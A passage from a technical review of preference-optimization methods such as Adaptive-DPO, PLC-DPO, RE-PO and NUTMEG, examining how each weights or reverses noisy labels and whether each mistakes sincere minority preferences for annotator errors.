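Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, apply weights to individual tokens. By "ambiguous" they mean text that appears in both responses in the same or similar words, which has nothing to do with annotators disagreeing. DPO raises the probability of such a token in one response and lowers it in the other, and they argue that the conflicting updates interfere with learning. Their method scores each token's similarity $S$ to the closest token in the other response and assigns the weight

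$$w = \begin{cases} (1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > a, \\ 1 & \text{if } b < S < a, \\ 1+S & \text{if } S < b. \end{cases}$$

A small added network learns the thresholds $a$ and $b$ during training, but the researchers chose the three formulas by hand. With $b$ at 0.4, a token unlike anything in the other response gets a weight of 1, and a token with a similarity of 0.39 gets 1.39, but one at 0.41 gets only 1. The stated purpose of the last formula is to emphasize the most distinctive tokens, yet those tokens get no extra weight.

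The method still beat DPO on every benchmark in the main comparison. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the Arena-Hard score from 26% to 41% and the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31% to 40%. Li and colleagues also tried five other curves, whose AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 15% to 37%. They compared the curves on the same benchmarks they used for the final results. They write that their curve rests on "empirical assumptions" and may not be the best. On the raw AlpacaEval measure, even random token weights scored 34%, three points above ordinary DPO.

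## Lowering the weight of minority preferences as if they were errors

Adaptive-DPO, a method for training image generators, deliberately lowers the weight of dissenting votes, whereas Selective DPO removes them as a side effect of removing difficult pairs. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the votes Adaptive-DPO targets "minority samples". They trace these votes to two sources, which the method treats the same way: annotators who were careless or misunderstood the task, and annotators with "valid but niche preferences", such as a personal or cultural taste for an unusual style.

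The team illustrates the two sources with pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 959,000 preferences between generated images. For a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, the annotator chose an image that the researchers consider obviously worse. For a fantasy illustration of a girl who used to be a cat, the researchers asked 25 people to compare the two images, and 18 preferred the one that the dataset lists as rejected. This 72/28 split is almost the same as the 70/30 example, and nothing suggests that the seven people who agreed with the original annotator made a mistake.

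### Random flips as a stand-in for a minority

Pick-a-Pic doesn't record which votes belong to a minority, so the researchers simulated minority votes by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, with a version of DPO for images. They scored the results with ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences to estimate how much people would like an image for a given prompt. The generator scored −0.15 before preference training, 0.16 after training on the original labels, and 0.00 after training with 20% of the labels flipped. Flipping those labels therefore removed about half of the gain from training.

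This is good evidence that errors do damage, but much weaker evidence about niche tastes. Random flips follow no pattern and affect all kinds of images equally, whereas people who share a taste for muted colors contradict the majority on particular pairs, always in the same direction. The team acknowledges that its flipped labels are "intrinsically different" from real minority samples, but its controlled tests don't include a coherent minority. Researchers could easily add one by relabeling a fifth of the pairs by a consistent rule, such as preferring the darker image, and measuring how much weight those votes lose.

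### How Adaptive-DPO scores a vote

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps. Its version of the margin $m$ compares how accurately the model predicts the noise in the preferred and rejected images, relative to a reference model. Adaptive-DPO computes the margin with $M$ versions of the model, namely the current one and a running average of its earlier states. From these margins it calculates a disagreement $c$, an instability $s$ and a score $u$:

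$$c = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma(\rho\, m_i), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (m_i - \bar m)^2, \qquad u = c\,s .$$

Disagreement is close to 1 when the model versions favor the rejected image, and instability is the variance of their margins. (The paper's names for them, "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", are misleading, because neither uses any information about annotators.) The loss on a pair is then

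$$-W \log\sigma(\beta m - \Gamma), \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}, \qquad \Gamma = k_2 u^2 + c_2 .$$

The multiplier $W$ shrinks as the score rises. When $k_2$ is negative, the offset $\Gamma$ is largest for low-scoring votes, so the model must reach a wider margin on votes that look like majority votes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose the formulas and constants by hand. They set $\rho$ to 15. They set $k_1$ to 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to 1 for the larger SDXL, so a vote with a score of 0.1 loses half its weight in the first model and 9% in the second. The table uses the Stable Diffusion 1.5 setting with made-up margins.

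| Margin, current model | Margin, averaged model | Disagreement | Instability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +0.5 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| −1.0 | −1.1 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.95 |

The paper describes the score as large when either disagreement or instability is large, but the score is their product, so both have to be large. In the last row, both versions of the model clearly rank the pair opposite to the vote, yet the vote keeps 95% of its weight because the margin has barely moved. An obvious mistake could therefore keep almost all its weight if the model has long ranked the pair the other way. In practice, the score does pick out random errors to some extent. After the team flipped 20% of the labels, votes with higher scores were more likely to have been flipped.

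In the 70/30 example, halving the weight of the 30 votes for B raises the margin from 8.5 to 15.4 and the fitted share of A from 0.70 to 0.82. A model that started out neutral then writes A almost 5 million times for every B. The offset also favors A, and if $\Gamma$ is 1 for the A votes and 0 for the B votes, the fitted share of A reaches 0.92. These effects would fade on a single isolated pair, because once the margin stops moving, the instability is zero and every vote has the same multiplier and offset, but real training rarely settles so completely.

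### Results on flipped and original labels

The table gives ImageReward scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Robust DPO is an earlier method for randomly flipped labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Even with 30% of the labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO scored higher than DPO did on the original data. The gap between the two methods was 0.36 points with 30% flipped and 0.27 with none, so most of the advantage has little to do with the flips. Zhang, Liu and colleagues take the gap at zero as a sign that the original dataset contains many minority samples. The new loss may also just train this generator better. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images, which does not try to detect dissenting votes, scored 0.31. The differences were much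 smaller on SDXL, where DPO scored 0.87, Robust DPO 0.93 and Adaptive-DPO 0.95.

Most of the gain comes from the multiplier, since removing the adaptive offset lowered the score only from 0.43 to 0.41. The results also depend heavily on the exact formula. Replacing $u$ with its square root in the multiplier cut the score to 0.21, and a sigmoid version scored 0.07, below ordinary DPO. Squaring $u$ lowered ImageReward to 0.37 but raised two of the other three measures. There is no theoretical reason to prefer one of these curves, so a developer with a new dataset would probably have to search for a suitable formula again.

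The measures can't show what a minority loses. Three of the study's four scoring models, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS, learned from pooled human preferences, and PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic itself. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested such models on prompts that explicitly specified unconventional images, with features such as poor lighting or unrealistic shapes. Each model had to choose between an image that followed the prompt and a more conventional one. PickScore chose the image that followed the prompt 85% of the time and ImageReward 76%, compared with 97% for BLIP, an image-text matching model with no preference training. When a prompt specified a fearful face, ImageReward chose the fearful one only 49% of the time.

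*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that preference-trained scoring models, including ImageReward and PickScore, favor attractive faces. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), HPS and ImageReward generally rank images of White people highest. If Adaptive-DPO made a generator stop reflecting an unusual taste, the generator's scores from these models would be more likely to rise than fall.

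### The case for siding with the majority

When a model knows nothing about its users, favoring the majority is a reasonable way to please as many of them as possible. If 70 people firmly want A and 30 firmly want B, a model that always produces A gives 70% of them what they want, while one that produces A 70% of the time for everyone satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This is a weak argument for Adaptive-DPO, however, because ordinary DPO already trains a model that starts out neutral between A and B to produce A nearly every time. Lowering the weight of the B votes would help the majority mainly where errors or limited training keep the model from learning what most people want.

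Guo and colleagues accept a mainstream default but object when it overrides a user's explicit request, because the user then has to adapt to the model's taste. They call this "reversed alignment". They point out that some recent generators produce both conventional and deliberately unconventional images well, so serving a minority need not make the default worse. That holds when the prompt shows what the user wants, but it doesn't help with a vague prompt, where the majority and minority share one margin.

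The other argument for lowering weights is that many recorded votes are worthless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in PRISM who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were also often inconsistent.

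Ghafouri and colleagues compare each person's answers with that person's other answers, while Adaptive-DPO compares each vote with what the model has learned from everyone. Someone who firmly holds a minority preference would pass the first test but fail the second. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding or down-weighting answers that reflect no preference and training on those that reflect genuine preferences, but they leave open whether this would improve reward models.

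### Evidence that dissent is often sincere

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their label. They disagreed on nearly half the posts. In 42.6% of the disagreements in the test set, they differed only on whether the post was hateful or offensive.

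If those splits came from careless reading, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. The researchers measured overlap as the number of words both people highlighted, divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. The overlap was at least one half in 58% of the pairs that chose different labels, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The average was 0.59 for pairs that chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs that chose the same one, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Apparently the annotators noticed the same things but disagreed about when offense becomes hatred.

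The evidence is limited because a short post may contain only one or two words worth highlighting, so even inattentive annotators could agree on them. Someone could also highlight the right words and then pick a label carelessly. With three annotators per post and no background information, Muhumuza and colleagues can't rule out noise or tell cultural differences from personal ones. Still, a rule that discounted the dissenting vote in every 2–1 split would lower the weight of many judgments based on the same words as the majority's.

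Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that dissenting votes on text, unlike those on images, are mainly errors, because people judge text by relatively simple criteria such as length or accuracy. The human comparisons in *Diverging Preferences* contradict this. Length contributed to disagreement in 38% of the split pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined in one dataset and 44% in the other, while errors or hallucinations in the responses contributed in only 14% and 24%. Even those disagreements are not all due to careless votes, since two people can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

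The same study tested whether a small gap between a reward model's two scores identifies a pair that divided the annotators. It compared divided pairs with pairs on which the annotators agreed. With the Bradley-Terry models that the team trained, the divided pair had the smaller gap only 44 to 49% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A vote against a 60/40 majority can therefore end up with the same negative margin as a misclick on a pair where everyone agrees. Adaptive-DPO also uses instability, which the study didn't test, but its disagreement term depends entirely on such margins.

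Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better by training models to predict both an average and a spread for each response. The training used every annotator's vote, including whether the preference was slight or significant. The models identified pairs that divided annotators 62% of the time in one dataset and 58% in the other, and were no less accurate at predicting which response people preferred. These detection rates are still far from reliable, and the training needs several votes per pair.

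A response can lose a vote and still be acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers let 20 Malaysians mark any number of responses to a prompt as acceptable instead of choosing one. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to most of the people who rated them.

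That percentage is not strong evidence of several coherent points of view, because the raters accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same result. The study does show how much a forced choice leaves out. In the 70/30 example, some of the 70 people who chose A may also have found B acceptable, but their votes would not show it.

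Methods for noisy labels often fail to distinguish clearly between errors and sincere dissent. Kim and colleagues, who developed DPO-PRO, list "human subjectivity" as a source of noise alongside irrational behavior. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts labels into clean, flipped and tied, with no separate category for sincere dissent.

### NUTMEG: one answer per group

Statisticians have long estimated which annotators are unreliable by checking how often they depart from the consensus. MACE, a standard method, assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators either report it or answer without regard to it, which is called spamming. Someone who sincerely disagrees with the majority then looks like a spammer. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) relax the single-label assumption so that an item's true label can differ between subgroups, and an annotator who isn't spamming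 reports their own group's label.

NUTMEG estimates each group's labels and each annotator's reliability together. If most members of a group give the same answer, the method treats it as that group's view, even if everyone else disagrees. If one member keeps departing from the group across many items, the method infers that this person is often spamming and gives their votes less influence.

Suppose a group's only vote on a new item is for B. If the annotator spams 20% of the time, choosing randomly between A and B when doing so, they report the group's view 90% of the time, so B is 90% likely to be that view. If the annotator spams 80% of the time, B is only 60% likely to be the group's view. Because the vote is the same in both cases, only the annotator's record on other items can show how reliable it is.

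Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE and simple majority voting recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

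The method needs a lot of data about small groups. Five votes per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's labels when the minority was 30%, but even 15 votes per item didn't reach that level when it was 10%. The researchers assigned annotators at random, which left many items with few or no votes from the minority. Recruiting a fixed number of people from each group would be cheaper than collecting more votes overall.

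The team grouped annotators by gender, age, race and education, using real ratings of how polite or offensive texts were. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes or on the raw votes. NUTMEG did not significantly improve predictions of offensiveness ratings. The team interprets this to mean that people disagreed about offensiveness, but not along those demographic lines.

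To use NUTMEG on preference pairs, a developer would need a subgroup label for every annotator, identifiers that link each person's votes, and several votes on the same pair. Datasets with one vote per prompt don't meet the last requirement. In the two-camp version of the 70/30 example, if the labels matched the camps, NUTMEG could record A as one camp's choice and B as the other's. If the labels instead identified only two age groups, each split 35 to 15 in favor of A, it would record A for both and treat the 30 votes for B as spam.

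### Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization

Adaptive-DPO has to guess which votes belong to a minority. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, know, because they use PRISM participants' countries to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries. They start from a "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, which represents mainstream opinion. Let $p$ be the probability that this model gives to the choice an annotator recorded. The method first keeps only the pairs where $p$ is below a threshold, by default 0.5, so that it trains on choices where the country departs from the global model. It then multiplies the loss on each pair by

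$$W = \min\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p},\, 1\right)^{1/T},$$

where the designer sets the temperature $T$, by default to 1. The multiplier is 0.43 if the global model gives the recorded choice a probability of 30%, and only 0.05 if it gives 5%. Having selected the pairs on which the country departs from the mainstream, the method gives the least weight to the largest departures.

Oh and colleagues give two reasons for lowering the weight of votes that disagree strongly with the global model. They see small disagreements as subtle cultural differences worth learning, but think large ones could skew the model towards extreme views. They also argue that a vote reflects either a genuine preference or noise, and that noise becomes the more likely explanation as the disagreement grows.

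The argument about noise works only if the country's genuine preferences resemble the global ones. Suppose that 10% of votes are random and the global model gives a recorded choice a probability of 5%. If people in the country genuinely prefer that response 5% of the time, the chance that the vote is genuine is 47%. If they prefer it 95% of the time, the chance is 94%. The multiplier is the same in both cases, although the second is the kind of cultural difference the method is supposed to find.

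The multiplier also cancels the extra weight that a reward model's loss gives to badly fitted pairs. At the start, when the country's model is still identical to the global one, the loss gives a pair a weight of $1-p$.

| Global probability of the recorded choice | Built-in weight | Multiplier | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
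| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For $p$ below one half, the combined weight is exactly $p$. A choice to which the global model assigns a 5% probability gets only as much weight as a 95% choice would get in ordinary training. If the 30 voters for B in the running example all came from one country, and the global model put B at 30%, their votes would start at less than half their usual weight. The votes are unanimous within that country, so the country's model could still learn to prefer B, but more slowly than it learns milder differences.

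The experiments allow a direct check because the team reports accuracy both on all of a country's held-out pairs and on only those where the country's preferences differ from the global model's. These accuracies are percentages averaged over the seven countries for the smaller of two reward models.

| Training | All pairs | Pairs where the country departs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1 | 27.4 |
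| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Filter and weights | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Used alone, the weights reduce accuracy on the departing pairs from 27.4% to 18.2% and slightly reduce overall accuracy. They help only when applied after the filter. Training on the filtered pairs without the weights makes the model contradict the global model even where the country agrees with it, and the weights limit this overcorrection. Selecting pairs by disagreement seems useful, since training with the same weights on a random selection of equal size gave an overall accuracy of only 60.3%.

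The tuned version has the highest overall accuracy, but on departing pairs it is barely ahead of ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers seem to have tuned the threshold and temperature on the same data they used for the reported evaluation. With the larger Tülu 3 reward model, the weights alone scored 63.0% overall and ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.9%. Adding the filter to the weights lowered the score to 61.4%.

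Oh and colleagues caution that a higher score on departing pairs isn't necessarily better, because it may come from a model skewed towards extreme opinions. Some of the most extreme responses look like junk, such as one that answers a question about slices of cheesecake and then runs on into stray computer code. But another describes a political party as one for middle-aged white people, which the team classes as an unwarranted opinion. Some users might sincerely prefer a chatbot that speaks so bluntly. If lower accuracy on departing pairs can count as a success, readers can't tell from the score whether the method removed errors or opinions.

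PRISM participants rated each response on a 100-point scale, which is a more direct sign of how much a departure matters. In one of the team's examples, a Canadian rated two answers about Nietzsche 92 and 52, and the pair received a multiplier of 0.25. A Chilean rated two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, and that pair received 0.5. The 40-point preference got half the multiplier of the one-point preference because the formula uses only the global model's scores.

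## Estimating which preference labels are wrong

If labels are wrong at random and at a known rate, correcting for the errors takes only a little algebra. Suppose a share $s$ of people really prefer A, and each vote has a probability $\varepsilon$ of entering the dataset the wrong way round. The recorded share is then

$$q = s + (1-2s)\,\varepsilon .$$

*ROPO* (2024) proves that this is also the share that DPO fits. With a flip rate of 30%, a unanimous preference for A looks exactly like the 70/30 example. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for this with a loss called rDPO, whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. But the designer must supply $\varepsilon$, and the result depends heavily on it.

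| Assumed flip rate | Fitted share of A | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 16.1 |
| 30% | approaches 1 | grows without limit |

The hundred votes fit every row equally well. Ignoring the errors also reduces accuracy. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), DPO's preference accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%. The paper's method, Dr.DPO, which adjusts the weight of each pair, did better, but its accuracy still fell from 66.2% to 58.8%.

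Newer methods estimate label errors from the data by judging each label, scoring each annotator or learning a weighting function. They all take their evidence from the model being trained, which has learned mostly from the majority.

### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO, the method from Cho and colleagues, compares each pair's margin with a running average over recent batches. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the margin exceeds that average. The program computes three scores,

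$$c_1 + \frac{z}{\tau_d} \;\;(\text{clean}), \qquad c_2 - \frac{z}{\tau_d} \;\;(\text{flipped}), \qquad c_3 - \frac{|z|}{\tau_t} \;\;(\text{tied}),$$

then exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1. The main experiments set $\tau_d$ to 0.55 and $\tau_t$ to 1.15. Cho and colleagues leave the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ out of their list of settings, so the table assumes that they are equal.

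| $z$ | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.3 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

The clean share of a pair uses the usual DPO loss, and the flipped share uses the DPO loss for the opposite vote. The tied share uses $\log(1+e^{|\beta m|})$, which is lowest at a margin of zero. This loss equals the DPO loss for a vote against whichever response the model currently ranks higher.

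Because $z$ is measured from the average margin, a pair can have a positive margin and still have a negative $z$ once that average is well above zero. The method may then reverse a label that matches the model's own ranking. In one test the researchers altered only 5% of the labels, yet "flipped" was the largest share for 26% of pairs. Some of those reversals were probably justified, since a separate reward model's rankings contradicted 23% of the unaltered labels in a held-out sample.

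PLC-DPO makes no corrections during the first 7% of training, when margins are still too small to be informative. Corrections then increase gradually to a maximum of 85%, and a pair gets a large correction only if one of its shares clearly dominates. A pair with three equal shares gets ordinary DPO. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, give a theoretical reason for waiting. They find that down-weighting suspicious pairs reduces the bias from random flips once the flip rate exceeds the average probability the model assigns to the wrong response. That probability is one half at the start, so for any flip rate below 50%, early down-weighting removes more good signal than noise.

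The experiments support this. Removing the warm-up and the confidence rule cut PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%. On data with 20% of the labels flipped, extending the warm-up to 30% of training raised the average on another set of benchmarks from 71.0% to 73.6%.

The main comparison covers four datasets and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. A reward model compared each method's responses with those of a DPO model trained on the same data. The table gives average win rates.

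| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr.DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which are comparatively clean, PLC-DPO does no better than DPO. When the team flipped 30% of the labels in those datasets, PLC-DPO's win rates rose to 72.3% and 69.5%, although ROPO came close with 69.3% and 68.7%. PLC-DPO's advantage over ROPO is that it doesn't collapse on clean data. Most of PLC-DPO's gain comes from reversing labels. With a smaller model, removing the flipped category cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied category cut it only to 57.6%.

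It is less clear whether the method reverses the right labels. With 20% of labels altered at random, the flipped share averaged 0.47 on altered pairs and 0.20 on the rest. But when the team altered what it calls hard pairs, the flipped share at low alteration rates was higher on the unaltered pairs. At a 5% rate, it averaged 0.07 on altered pairs and 0.28 on unaltered ones, and it was clearly higher on altered pairs only when the rate reached 30%. One possible reason is that the model already contradicted the labels of many hard pairs, so altering those labels made them match the model.

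Cho and colleagues tested the method on human disagreement using MultiPref, a dataset with several votes per pair. The average tied share was 0.081 for 4,413 unanimous pairs, 0.090 for 4,774 pairs on which annotators disagreed, and 0.100 for 1,274 pairs that annotators most often called a tie. These differences are statistically significant because there are so many pairs, but they are very small. Even when annotators disagreed, the "clean" and "flipped" shares together averaged about nine tenths. Cho and colleagues also don't report the flipped share for dissenting votes, which would show how often the method reverses a minority's choice.

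Besides the three constants, the designer sets two temperatures, the length of the warm-up, the maximum correction, the strength of the confidence rule and the speed of the running average. These choices affect the size of the gain, but the method beat DPO in all 24 variations tested, with win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%.

### Scoring the annotators

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often each annotator is right. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for inferring hidden facts, to alternate between guessing whether each label matches the "noise-free" preference for its pair and updating the model that produced the guesses.

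Let $p$ be the model's probability for the recorded choice and $\eta$ the annotator's current reliability. The estimated probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)} .$$

The annotator's new reliability is the average $w$ over their labels. Suppose Maya, Omar and Lena each judge the same three pairs, and on every pair the model gives one response a probability of 0.8. All three start with a reliability of 0.9. A vote for the more probable response has a $w$ of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) = 0.97, and a vote against it has a $w$ of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. Maya votes for the more probable response three times, Omar twice and Lena never, so after one round their reliabilities are 0.97, 0.88 and 0.69. The table shows further rounds with the model held fixed.

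| Annotator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Omar | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Lena | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0 |

The language model then trains on each pair with the loss $-w\log p - (1-w)\log(1-p)$, which mixes the recorded vote with its opposite. Apart from the factor $\beta$, the net push towards the recorded choice is $w - p$. In the first round, the push for one of Lena's votes is 0.49, compared with 0.80 under DPO. It drops to 0.16 in the second round. In the third, $w$ falls to 0.12 and the push becomes −0.08, so her vote trains the model towards the response she rejected.

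In actual training, the model also changes, and after each batch the estimate of an annotator's reliability moves only a tenth of the way towards the new average. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. This is a strong condition, because the purpose of training is to produce such a model. In a test with a small Qwen model, they treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random errors, and the estimates closely tracked the real error rates. The test did not include annotators who systematically disagreed with GPT-4o.

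The main experiments treat every label as coming from one imaginary annotator, because their datasets lack annotator identifiers. RE-PO therefore in effect estimates a single flip rate for the whole dataset rather than each annotator's reliability, whereas rDPO needs the designer to supply that rate. RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3 8B. With rDPO, the rates were 28.1% and 37.3%.

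The gain for Mistral is sensitive to the starting reliability and to how fast the reliability changes. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 lowered the win rate to about 31%, and varying the speed of change produced win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%. The main results use the values that scored best on this benchmark. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, RE-PO averaged slightly below DPO, though with different training settings and a different judge.

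MultiPref does identify its annotators, so RE-PO could estimate a reliability for each of the 227. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and a second judge found similar gains. Most of the reliabilities were close to 1, but a minority of annotators scored much lower. Cao and colleagues describe this minority's labels as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences" and conclude that the method found noisy annotators.

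Lena's votes would fit that description whether she was careless or had different tastes. Cao and colleagues' method, like MACE, assumes one correct answer for each pair. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look correct, but they don't discuss annotators who reliably hold a minority view. MultiPref has several votes per pair, so it could be used to check for such annotators. If low-scoring annotators tend to agree with one another when they depart from the majority, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. NUTMEG makes this kind of comparison by scoring people against their own group.

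Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, score annotators from −1 to 1. Random clicking scores 0, and consistently reversing the shared ranking scores −1. The score distinguishes Lena from a careless annotator, but the paper calls people like her "adversarial", and the method learns from their votes by reversing them. A mixture model gives different sets of annotators their own rankings, so it would not have to treat her votes as inverted.

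### Judging the weights by their effect

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to weight preference pairs. Training has two levels. The inner level trains the language model on noisy pairs with the current weights. The outer level updates the small network so that the resulting language model does better on a separate objective. Normally that objective is the loss on a small set of trusted labels.

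The program makes a trial update to the language model and finds the direction in which the outer loss changes fastest. It then moves the model's parameters slightly in both directions along that line and measures how each training pair's loss changes. If training on a pair would lower the outer loss, the network learns to give similar pairs more weight.

The theorem behind the method concerns an ideal case. Weights shift the share that DPO fits, as the multipliers in the 70/30 example did. If votes for A have weight $g_A$ and votes for B have weight $g_B$, recovering the true share $s$ from the recorded share $q$ requires

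$$\frac{g_A}{g_B} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{q/(1-q)} .$$

Qu and colleagues prove that the best outer-level weights have exactly this ratio, provided that the outer labels are clean, the data are unlimited and the model can set each pair's margin freely. The proof is short because, under these assumptions, the outer loss is lowest at the true share and the weights are flexible enough to reach it. The theorem has one advantage over RE-PO's assumption, which is that the true share need not be 0 or 1. If 90% of people really prefer A and errors have reduced the recorded share to 70%, each A vote should weigh 3.9 times as much as a B vote. If the recorded share is 70% because 30% of people really prefer B, the ideal ratio is 1 and the minority keeps its full weight.

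The practical method works without the trusted labels. It translates prompts into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. If the language model gives one response a probability of at least 60% under the original prompt, that response becomes the target for the translated prompt. The outer objective therefore rewards the model for ranking responses the same way under both prompts, even if the ranking is wrong.

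Qu and colleagues checked this substitute with models trained on unaltered labels. At the 60% threshold, the models' choices matched the dataset's labels 83% of the time for summaries and 76% for dialogues. Translation left the preferred response unchanged 94% of the time for summaries and 97% for dialogues. The targets may be worse when the models have learned from flipped labels, which is the situation the method was designed for.

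The main experiments trained Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's HH dialogues with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped at random. GPT-5.1 compared the trained models' responses to 800 prompts with those of a standard DPO model. The fixed rule in the table gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(\beta m)$, and the trusted-label version learns from 256 or 512 pairs whose labels three language models had checked.

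| Win rate (%) | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogues, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Fixed rule | 55.0 | 61.5 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 37.5 |
| Learned, trusted labels | 52.8 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 73.4 | 39.0 |
| Learned, translated prompts | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

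Ties are counted separately, so a method can beat DPO with a win rate below 50%. In the last column, the method with translated prompts won 40.6% of comparisons and lost about 17%. It matches or beats the version with trusted labels in most columns. The team attributes this partly to the difficulty of making a small trusted set representative. How much learning the weights helps depends on the flip rate, and at some rates the fixed rule does about as well.

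The learned weights separate flipped labels from the rest only when errors are fairly rare. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, unaltered pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. For dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups.

The researchers chose the form of the weighting function, the translation language, how often the network updates and the 60% threshold. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate was 61.6% with that threshold, 54.6% with a threshold of 55% and 50.9% with one of 70%. Like the tests of Adaptive-DPO, these experiments added only random flips, not a minority with consistently different preferences.

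### Errors inside a response

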